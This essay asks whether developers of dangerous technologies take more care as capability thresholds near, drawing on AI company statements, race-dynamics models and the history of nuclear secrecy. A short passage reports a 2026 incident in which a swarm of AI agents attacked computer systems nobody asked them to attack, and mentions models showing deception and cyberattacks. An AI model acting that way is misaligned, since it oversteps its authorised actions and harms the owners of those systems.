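# Do technical communities become more cautious as dangerous capabilities approach?

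## What is the expectation, and what would count as evidence for it?

Some technologies can cause severe harm once they become capable enough. Many people who build or study them expect developers to take more care as that point approaches, even if they take little while it is far off.

Scientists and engineers have approached potentially dangerous capabilities several times since 1939, when nuclear physicists learned that splitting uranium might release enough energy for a bomb. Biologists did so in the 1970s with recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms), and virologists did so with gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a virus more contagious or more deadly). Other cases are human germline editing (changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants would inherit), mirror life (hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural cells),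 and artificial intelligence. Several frontier AI developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, describe the systems they are building as potentially catastrophic.

The expectation matters because it affects when to argue for restraint. Someone who trusts it can let development continue for now and leave the argument about stopping for later, while someone who doubts it has to argue for restraint when the danger still looks remote and people are hardest to persuade.

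### The expectation in its strongest form

At its weakest the expectation is a hunch about human nature. It can also take the form of an argument with three premises:

1. As a technology approaches a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could cause severe harm, the danger becomes easier to see, because tests and accidents replace speculation.
2. People will pay more to avoid a danger that they can see than one that they can only imagine.
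3. The evidence arrives early enough, and developers keep enough control, for the extra care to prevent the harm.

If all three premises hold, people who would not stop early will still stop in time. The conclusion depends most on the third, since developers could grow more careful at every step and still be too late.

In February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, applied the expectation to his own company. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that as OpenAI's systems came closer to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans), "we are becoming increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models". He left most of the more demanding steps for later. OpenAI would change its release plans if the balance of benefit and harm from releasing models shifted. Independent review before training might become important "at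 some point", and AGI projects would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". Until then, the company planned to keep releasing stronger models so that society could learn from them while the stakes were fairly low.

Two weeks later a rival company, Anthropic, reached a similar position through different reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It admitted that it did not know how hard it would be to achieve alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. It sketched optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. If the evidence pointed to the pessimistic one, Anthropic would "sound the alarm", and in a slightly milder case it might help to halt AI progress while safety research caught up. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a capability threshold only if they could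 meet safety standards.

Anthropic expected much of the relevant evidence to come from stronger models, because many of its most serious concerns "might only arise with near-human-level systems". But it warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", and that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. It therefore planned to keep assuming that a pessimistic scenario might be the true one until there was sufficient evidence against it.

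Critics doubted developers' willingness to stop more than their ability to recognize danger. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Altman in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* by comparing OpenAI to an oil company that doesn't regret its past business, has no plan to change its present business, and promises to get everything right "at some indefinite point in the future". Alexander wondered whether such a company's profits would bias it toward waiting for a final proof of crisis that never comes. The researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, raised a similar doubt about Anthropic. He wrote that its founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that the company had not explained why it would resist them. Both objections challenge the second premise, because as a danger becomes easier to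 see, ignoring it may also become more profitable, and competition between developers can increase the temptation to do so.

Other people place their hopes in warning incidents, events that reveal a danger without causing a catastrophe. In a story common in AI safety circles, AI grows more capable along a path that people can follow, until a system does something alarming but survivable. Shocked governments and companies then find it much easier to agree on limits, perhaps including a moratorium (an agreed, temporary halt to a named kind of work). Some have concluded that a pause should wait, because pausing early would also postpone the incidents that could win support for a longer one. For this to work, AI systems must become able to do noticeable damage well before they can do irreversible damage, and somebody must notice in between. If dangerous skills tend to arrive together, that interval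 may be short.

### The argument for waiting

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest defence of having waited, while arguing that the time for waiting was over. As recently as January 2026, in an essay previewed by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei had warned of "almost unimaginable power" but still regarded any substantial slowdown as untenable. By September he wanted pacing, or slowing but not halting the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

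Amodei gave two reasons. One was that recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors with less and less human involvement, had sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

Proposals to pause had circulated since 2023, but Amodei thought they "made little sense back then". The value of a slowdown depends on what people do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about how such behaviour arises or how to prevent it. Amodei compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show these behaviours,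 and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

On this reasoning, the value of a pause is its length multiplied by the rate at which researchers learn during it, and that rate rises as models improve. If developers can pause for only a limited total time, they should pause late. The argument depends on that limit. If pausing early did not reduce the time available for later pauses, low research productivity in 2023 would be a reason to expect less from an early pause, but not to delay it.

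The contrast between the years is probably also exaggerated. In 2023 Anthropic reported real progress in understanding how its models worked internally, and thought that some of their faults, such as dishonesty and a tendency to flatter users, might represent problems in human-level AI. That made those models a better research subject than bacteria. Amodei also named a second use for the time, public deliberation about how society should use the technology, which doesn't require powerful models and could have started in 2023.

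A deeper difficulty is that the argument gives no point at which to stop. Next year's models will always teach researchers more than this year's, so a developer who follows the argument needs some other way to tell when to slow down. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who writes on AI risk, compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026) recalled the image in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, saying that Amodei was offering to slow to about 50, when a driver who cannot see the edge ought to stop the car. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted to slow down for "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build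 AI safely.

Some people also defend late caution as a fallback. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a global pause. If that proves impossible, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasts, and to spend those months on alignment research with AI just short of superintelligence. He calls this plan dangerous and says that people in AI safety mostly prepared for something like it until about 2023.

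Estimates differ on how long such a pause would last and how long alignment needs. Amodei speaks of a year or two. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and so wants a pause as soon as possible. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left to use. If Lifland is right about the time needed and CA23 about the time available, developers could become very careful at the end, as the expectation predicts, and still fall years short of the time needed.

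### Will anyone know when the time has come?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of superhuman AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will be no clear signal that it is time to act. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room while smoke poured in. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had each reported it independently at that rate, at least one would have done so in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³), but only three groups out of eight reported it. Of the students who sat with two actors feigning indifference, 10 percent reported it.

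Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and then mistake one another's calm for evidence that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody will look foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs but no clear alarm. The signs would always be "arguable", because when a machine masters a task, observers can conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. He drew that conclusion about chess himself after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

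Yudkowsky added that forecasts are little help. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before the brothers flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat they were sure AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers.

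These stories are stronger evidence against outsiders' foresight than against developers'. Yudkowsky grants that Fermi knew well enough what was coming three months before the first reactor ran, because by then Fermi was directing the work. The expectation is about people in Fermi's position, who may see the danger coming, perhaps months ahead.

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that people are not waiting for an alarm and would not reliably obey one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an actual fire alarm rang and participants stayed where they were, surrounded by actors who did not react. Grace thinks societies respond to danger through "accumulating evidence and escalating discussion and brave people calling the problem early". Grace's examples include recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons, which prompted considerable caution without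 a single moment when worry became respectable. Grace accepts that fear of looking frightened may reduce caution, and admits that for AI the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". One reader was less hopeful, citing COVID-19 and the Challenger disaster as evidence that people seldom coordinate well ahead of a risk.

If Grace is right, caution should build gradually from early on, starting with a few individuals, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, most people should not become cautious until very near the end, whatever the evidence.

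Evidence from 2026 so far gives some support to both views. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) wrote that people in his field "always knew this moment would come", when the nearness of AGI would turn the worries of a few philosophers and bloggers into a mass phenomenon. This roughly matches Grace's view. But when Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident as grounds for slowing down, he conceded that others could easily dismiss it because nobody was harmed, the economic damage was minimal, and it could be seen as one company's failure.

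### What counts as caution

Worry is cheap, so a test of the expectation has to look at conduct. Caution, in the sense that matters here, is action that costs its taker time, money, credit or capability and that aims to lower a risk. A scale of five grades covers most of what developers do:

1. Stated concern. People say that the technology is dangerous. Altman did so in 2024, when, according to Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), he was increasingly worried about how to deploy more capable models responsibly.
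2. Testing. Developers look for the danger, for instance by checking whether a model can break into a computer network.
3. Safeguards. They carry on, but behind containment, security or filters.
4. Restricted publication or release. They keep a result secret, or give a product only to selected users.
5. Slowed or stopped development. They delay the work itself, or agree to a moratorium.

The scale includes stated concern to mark the point at which people have noticed a danger but have not yet given up anything to reduce it. Stated concern alone does not count as caution. The grades are ordered roughly by how much people give up, from least to most, with exceptions, since building a secure laboratory can require a greater sacrifice than a short delay.

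Relative caution is caution compared with the size of the danger at the time, and it can fall while absolute caution rises. Suppose a developer tests one model for two weeks and its successor for four. The worst accident would cost ten million dollars with the first model and a billion with the second. Testing has doubled, but testing per dollar at risk has fallen fifty-fold. Real dangers can seldom be measured in dollars, but it is often clear whether relative caution is rising or falling. Developers have endorsed the relative standard. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, and Amodei asks that risk prevention have "time to keep up".

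Thresholds exist even if nobody has written them down, and developers may recognise one only after they have crossed it. Caution rises as the expectation predicts if developers adopt more demanding precautions as they approach a threshold and before they reach it. It stalls if concern grows but more demanding precautions do not follow, or if precautions stay the same while the technology becomes more dangerous. It reverses if developers drop a safeguard, publish what they had withheld or resume work they had stopped while the danger is as great as before. Relaxing a rule because good experiments have shown the danger to be small is not such a reversal, since the rule has served its purpose. Relaxing it lowers absolute caution, but not necessarily caution relative to the danger.

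Four questions make it possible to compare cases as unlike as uranium and language models:

- When did caution come, relative to the capability? Restraint before a threshold supports the expectation. Restraint that begins only after an explosion or an outbreak suggests that people learn from harm, which is a much less comforting idea.
- What did it cost? A company that holds back a model because it lacks the computer chips to run it has given up nothing for safety. The delays in AI training in 2026 need the same scrutiny.
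- Who imposed it? The expectation concerns the people who do the work. If a government or a funder forced them to stop, their own growing awareness of the danger may have had little to do with it.
- What ended it? Developers may resume because the evidence reassured them, because a rival was catching up, or because the agreement ran out and nobody cared to renew it. Only reassuring evidence gives anyone else a reason to relax.

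## Why might developers take more care near a threshold, and why might they take less?

As a developer nears a capability threshold, it has better evidence of the danger and more to lose from an accident. But it may also have closer rivals, more money tied up in the project and staff who have got used to small failures. Developers become more cautious only where the reasons for care outweigh these pressures.

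### Pressures towards care

Better evidence is probably the strongest reason developers might take more care near a threshold. Doubters can dismiss a forecast more easily than a test showing that an AI model can break into a computer network. Good evidence also brings people's estimates of the danger closer together, which makes it easier for them to agree on a precaution.

Developers also have more to lose personally as a threshold nears. A researcher whose invention might kill people in forty years will probably have retired by then, but harm that could come next year threatens the researcher's career and the employer's survival. Liability law can raise these stakes further. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled two players racing to deploy AGI and found that a penalty paid only by whoever deploys an unsafe system can remove the incentive to deploy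 too early. The penalty has to be about twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. Nobody could collect it after human extinction, but Tan argues that it would still deter developers, because they cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be that bad or a smaller disaster they would have to pay for. It deters a company with few assets less, because bankruptcy limits what the company can lose.

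Legislators, journalists and insurers also seldom spend much time on a hypothetical capability, but they will on a demonstrated one, and a developer under scrutiny has more to fear from being careless. However, investors and competitors learn from the same attention that the capability is real and close. This can attract rivals, and a developer that takes care then risks falling behind them.

### Pressures against it

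Developers give up more money by stopping near the end of a project than at the start. Suppose a system will cost $10 billion to build and will earn $12 billion. A developer who stops on the first day forgoes a profit of $2 billion. One who stops after spending $9 billion forgoes $11 billion, because finishing would cost only $1 billion more and bring in the full $12 billion. This is a rational reason to continue, and the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people carry on because they can't bear to have wasted what they have spent, adds to it. So as the project advances, the evidence of danger has to keep getting stronger just to make stopping as attractive as it was before.

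People also get used to things going slightly wrong. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated and concluded that the seals had enough safety margin, and the flights continued. Later flights caused more damage, but the shuttle always returned safely, and engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept a widening range of damage as normal. On the eve of the Challenger launch in January 1986, Thiokol engineers argued for a delay because of unusual cold, but their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

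In Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch, people followed the procedures for assessing risk and hardly anyone broke a rule. Each safe shuttle return seemed to confirm the previous assessment. An incident that harms nobody can therefore make people less cautious, because they may take it as proof that the system tolerates faults. But Vaughan studied a case that ended in disaster, and many other organizations must have tolerated an anomaly and been right to.

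A laboratory can also become more or less cautious as its staff changes. If 20 of its 100 researchers think its work is too dangerous and half of them resign, the share of worried researchers falls from 20 percent to about 11, although nobody has changed their mind. But worried people sometimes join a laboratory to make it safer, which raises that share. Among companies, caution can fall if investors favour the faster ones.

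### A race in which safety costs speed

Rivalry is the pressure that theorists have worked out in most detail. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. When *μ* is large, ability largely decides the race. When it is small, teams can gain a lot by cutting corners.
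2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e*, or enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

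In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than seeing a rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The team's own AI also becomes more dangerous, but this matters only if that team wins, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

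With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Each of the five is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own cuts to safety, but a small cut improves its chance of winning as much as it would with two teams.

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not the others', it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, or complete safety, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the top team's choice depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. It chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again capped at 1. If it chose any more safety than *Δ*/*e*, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

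Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster:

- If nobody knows any capability, it is 1 − *μ*/(*en*) when *μ* is below *en*, and zero otherwise.
- If each team knows only its own, it is 1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] when *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ] otherwise.
- If everyone knows everything, it is 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] when *μ* is below *e*. Otherwise it is that amount plus (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ].

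At an enmity of 1, these formulas give the following risks:

| Teams and *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information tends to raise the risk because teams cut corners when they can see that they are weak or that a rival is close. But neither more information nor more teams always raises the risk. With two teams and both enmity (*e*) and the importance of ability (*μ*) at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's. Extra teams can lower the risk when ability matters a great deal. If teams know only their own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five,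 because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to come first.

The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts. Its teams choose once, cannot negotiate, and can always make their AI completely safe by giving up some speed. The direction of the effects is what matters for whether developers take more care near a threshold. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the case of total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers approaching a threshold learn where they stand, which moves them towards the right of the table, where the risk is higher.

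But real rivals may start with mistaken beliefs. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that a competitor who overestimates a rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Better information would help in that case, and it can also lead a competitor who is far behind to give up.

### When developers can wait for safer technology

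Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied rival states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to use it more safely. In the earlier model, the leader takes more risk as its lead shrinks. In this one, the greatest danger may come from a state that is behind, if it is hostile enough to hate losing and capable enough to have a chance of winning. Such a state gambles by deploying technology it doesn't yet understand. Once it catches up, it has less need to gamble, so the shared risk falls. But if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is weak, that state holds back until it catches up, which makes a close race more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

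Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements can increase the danger. A state might leave its most powerful weapon unused because it has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and field a weaker one with a 2 percent chance. If researchers halve the larger risk, the state may decide that the powerful weapon is now safe enough to field, which raises the risk it runs from 2 percent to 10 percent. So a developer's spending on safety is not a reliable guide to its relative caution.

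### Should a leader wait?

Suppose that a leading developer's system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Delaying for more safety work would cut this to 3 percent, but with probability *q* a rival would take the lead in the meantime, and the rival's system has an 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the developer waits, the total risk in percent is 3(1 − *q*) + 8*q*, or 3 + 5*q*, so waiting lowers the risk only if *q* is below 0.4.

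Suppose the delay lasts six months. If the leader is two years ahead, *q* might be 0.1, and waiting lowers the total risk to 3.5 percent. If the lead has shrunk to three months, *q* might be 0.8, and waiting raises the total risk to 7 percent. The leader's own system becomes safer by the same amount in both cases, but in the second a catastrophe becomes more likely. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead is less than a month, most delays long enough to be useful would raise the total risk. Anthropic relies on a version of the rival argument in its 2026 safety policy.

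Whether waiting reduces the total risk depends heavily on the rival's risk, assumed here to be 8 percent. If it were 5 percent, the same as the leader's now, waiting would reduce the total risk for any *q* below 1. If it were 13 percent, waiting would reduce the total only if *q* were below 0.2. The leader has to estimate the rival's risk and has an interest in overestimating it. Two companies might each put their own risk at 5 percent and the other's at 8. At least one of them would be wrong, but both would have a reason to hurry.

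The calculation also counts only the first system's risk. If both companies will eventually deploy, and each system adds an independent risk regardless of order, the total risk is 12.6 percent without the delay and 10.8 percent with it. Waiting then helps even if the rival is certain to deploy first. The argument for deploying before a rival is strongest when the winner can prevent later dangers, or when being first determines the outcome.

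However, this calculation counts only catastrophes, and a leader who also wants to avoid losing the race will stop waiting well before *q* reaches 0.4. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

### Does restraint change what a rival does?

The example also assumes that the leader's choice doesn't affect *q*, although rivals watch each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves the racer's own interest, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If restraint has the opposite effect, *q* falls when the leader slows down.

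In Tan's model, developers have little reason to take more care near a threshold. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally, whoever caused it, so a player counts the same harm whether it deploys or lets its rival deploy. The harm cancels out when the player compares the two options, so making the catastrophe worse does not deter anyone. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss, and this region widens as the catastrophe grows. Disasters short of extinction wouldn't stop the race either, because the prize for coming first would remain.

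Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. When the risk is high, unconditional racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

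Waiting offers no protection in Tan's model because Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down, observe each other and respond. In one of their numerical examples from the middle range, a leader that slows down when its rival never will earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The leader does better to slow down if the rival will do the same after catching up.

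Fudenberg and Koh's result does not justify waiting until the last moment, because a leader in their model keeps racing if capabilities are already far ahead of safety research. A pause long enough for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave both firms exposed to disaster in the meantime. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, since a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowing about rivals' progress usually adds danger. However, teams in their model choose only once, so they can use that knowledge to compete but not to enforce a truce.

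Experiments offer a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps and paid more, but added to that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to the preregistered prediction, players facing the 90 percent maximum did not choose unsafe moves significantly less often than players facing 60 percent. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe moves, but that effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. These patterns came from exploratory work after the registered predictions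 had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment offers little evidence about dangers that everyone shares.

### When everyone means well

Restraint can fail even without rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Each member estimates an action's value with some error, so a harmful action goes ahead if even one member overestimates its value enough to take it. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, although many others could have done so and had not.

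If an action's true value is −1 and people's estimates of it have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person does so is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50 percent, with four people and 97 percent with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back more than their own judgment suggests, for instance by sharing their reasoning with the others or requiring a higher estimated benefit before acting alone.

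As a threshold approaches, better evidence makes the errors smaller. If their standard deviation halves, the risk with four people falls from about 50 percent to 9 percent. But more people usually become able to do the work as a technology matures, and with around thirty people the risk is back to 50 percent. A moratorium that needs everyone's consent has the same problem, because a single member who wrongly thinks it harmful can block it.

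### Do the people closest to a technology doubt it most?

The expectation that developers will take more care near a threshold assumes that they can see danger coming. MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that people who build a technology know its weak points and have doubts about it. Managers, funders and users who are committed to the technology but one step away from the technical work see mostly finished results and tend to be the most certain. Uncertainty is high again among outsiders, especially those who favour an alternative. The Challenger launch roughly fits this pattern, since the engineers who worked on the seals wanted to wait and their managers did not. If that is typical, the people who decide whether to stop often have the fewest doubts.

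In *Seductive Simulations?*, Lahsen (2005) tested the idea on climate models by observing and interviewing modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. The modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting flaws in their own models. Working closely with a model gives people knowledge of it, but can also make them attached to it. It was also often hard to say who was a producer and who was a user.

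### Where the predictions differ

After an alarming incident that harms nobody, developers are likely to become more careful if evidence drives their caution, but if habituation is stronger, they are likely to explain the incident, carry on, and accept a slightly worse one next time.

If caution depends mainly on the danger, developers should take more care as capabilities grow, whether or not a rival is close. If it depends on rivalry, they should drop precautions as their lead shrinks, even though the danger has grown. The race models disagree about who then takes the largest risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, a leader takes the largest risks when its rival has almost caught up. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile rival that is still some way behind can take the largest risks, but it should become more careful once it catches up.

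If Fudenberg and Koh are right, growing danger should eventually make mutual restraint possible, provided that firms can see what their rivals are doing and have not already gone too far. According to Tan, shared danger will not be enough, however great it is, and restraint will have to come from penalties or an agreement to share the prize.

The unilateralist's curse implies that restraint lasts longest where few people can do the work, and that the person who abandons restraint may be sincere and unusually optimistic. On MacKenzie's account, we should expect doubts among technical staff before they reach executives and funders. If many of the doubters leave, those who remain may sound more confident just as the laboratory's work becomes more dangerous.

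## Did nuclear physicists become more careful as the bomb came closer?

Nuclear physicists developed two dangerous capabilities within fourteen years of the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. American scientists tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the first hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses nuclear fusion, in November 1952.

Physicists showed caution by keeping results secret, by guarding against accidents, and by refusing to work on a weapon or urging their government not to build it. The same person could be cautious in one of these ways but not in another. Enrico Fermi, for example, opposed secrecy in 1939, but he took elaborate precautions when he started the first reactor in 1942 and called the hydrogen bomb evil in 1949.

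Until 1945 many of these physicists also had two fears that are easy to confuse, one of what a bomb could do in anyone's hands and the other of Germany building it first. The first is a reason for everyone to slow down, while the second is a reason to work as fast as possible and hide results from German scientists. A physicist who kept secrets in 1940 may therefore have had no wish to delay the bomb.

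### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about a nuclear bomb before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he thought of the chain reaction. If a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, those could make two more atoms release four, and so on. The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Szilard expected most people to find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

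The discovery of fission made a nuclear chain reaction plausible. In January 1939 Szilard asked Fermi to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest rival group, in Paris, that a cable about secrecy might follow. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot's group published their finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

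Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia University had found the same thing. On 15 March, as the group finished its papers, German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that majority voting like this is one of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse.

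At the end of March, Szilard's circle sent the French a full proposal. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, so that submission dates would show who had been first, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting the plan could work.

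Joliot refused to join the pact in early April, for several reasons that Weart identified. Joliot believed in open science, and his team expected someone to break the pact and take the credit. They needed published discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany. They had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had already announced the key result.

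On 22 April Joliot's group in France published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany two groups of scientists wrote to theirs. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's summary of her study, *New report* (2015), Joliot's publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

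### Physicists censor themselves

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly kept publishing. The United States government had a uranium committee by then, but it left decisions about secrecy to the physicists. Szilard told its chairman that young researchers who withheld their results would be making a sacrifice, and suggested adding to their salaries to compensate them.

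In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper, which concluded that a reactor would probably work. That spring he persuaded a graduate student to withhold a doctoral thesis already in proof. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that pointed to an easier route to a bomb, though Turner did not realize it.

Not everyone saw such connections. In June two Berkeley physicists published a result closely related to Turner's, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then set up, on his own initiative, a system in which journal editors sent him papers on fission and a committee of physicists read them by post. The journals printed the harmless papers. Sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers, and Breit promised their authors eventual publication with the original date. Within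 weeks his committee controlled American publication on fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

This was real caution, and physicists imposed it on themselves five years before the first bomb. They mainly risked losing credit for their discoveries, and Breit's promise meant that credit would only be delayed. Inference (2021) notes, for example, that the discoverers of plutonium had to wait until after the war to publish the details.

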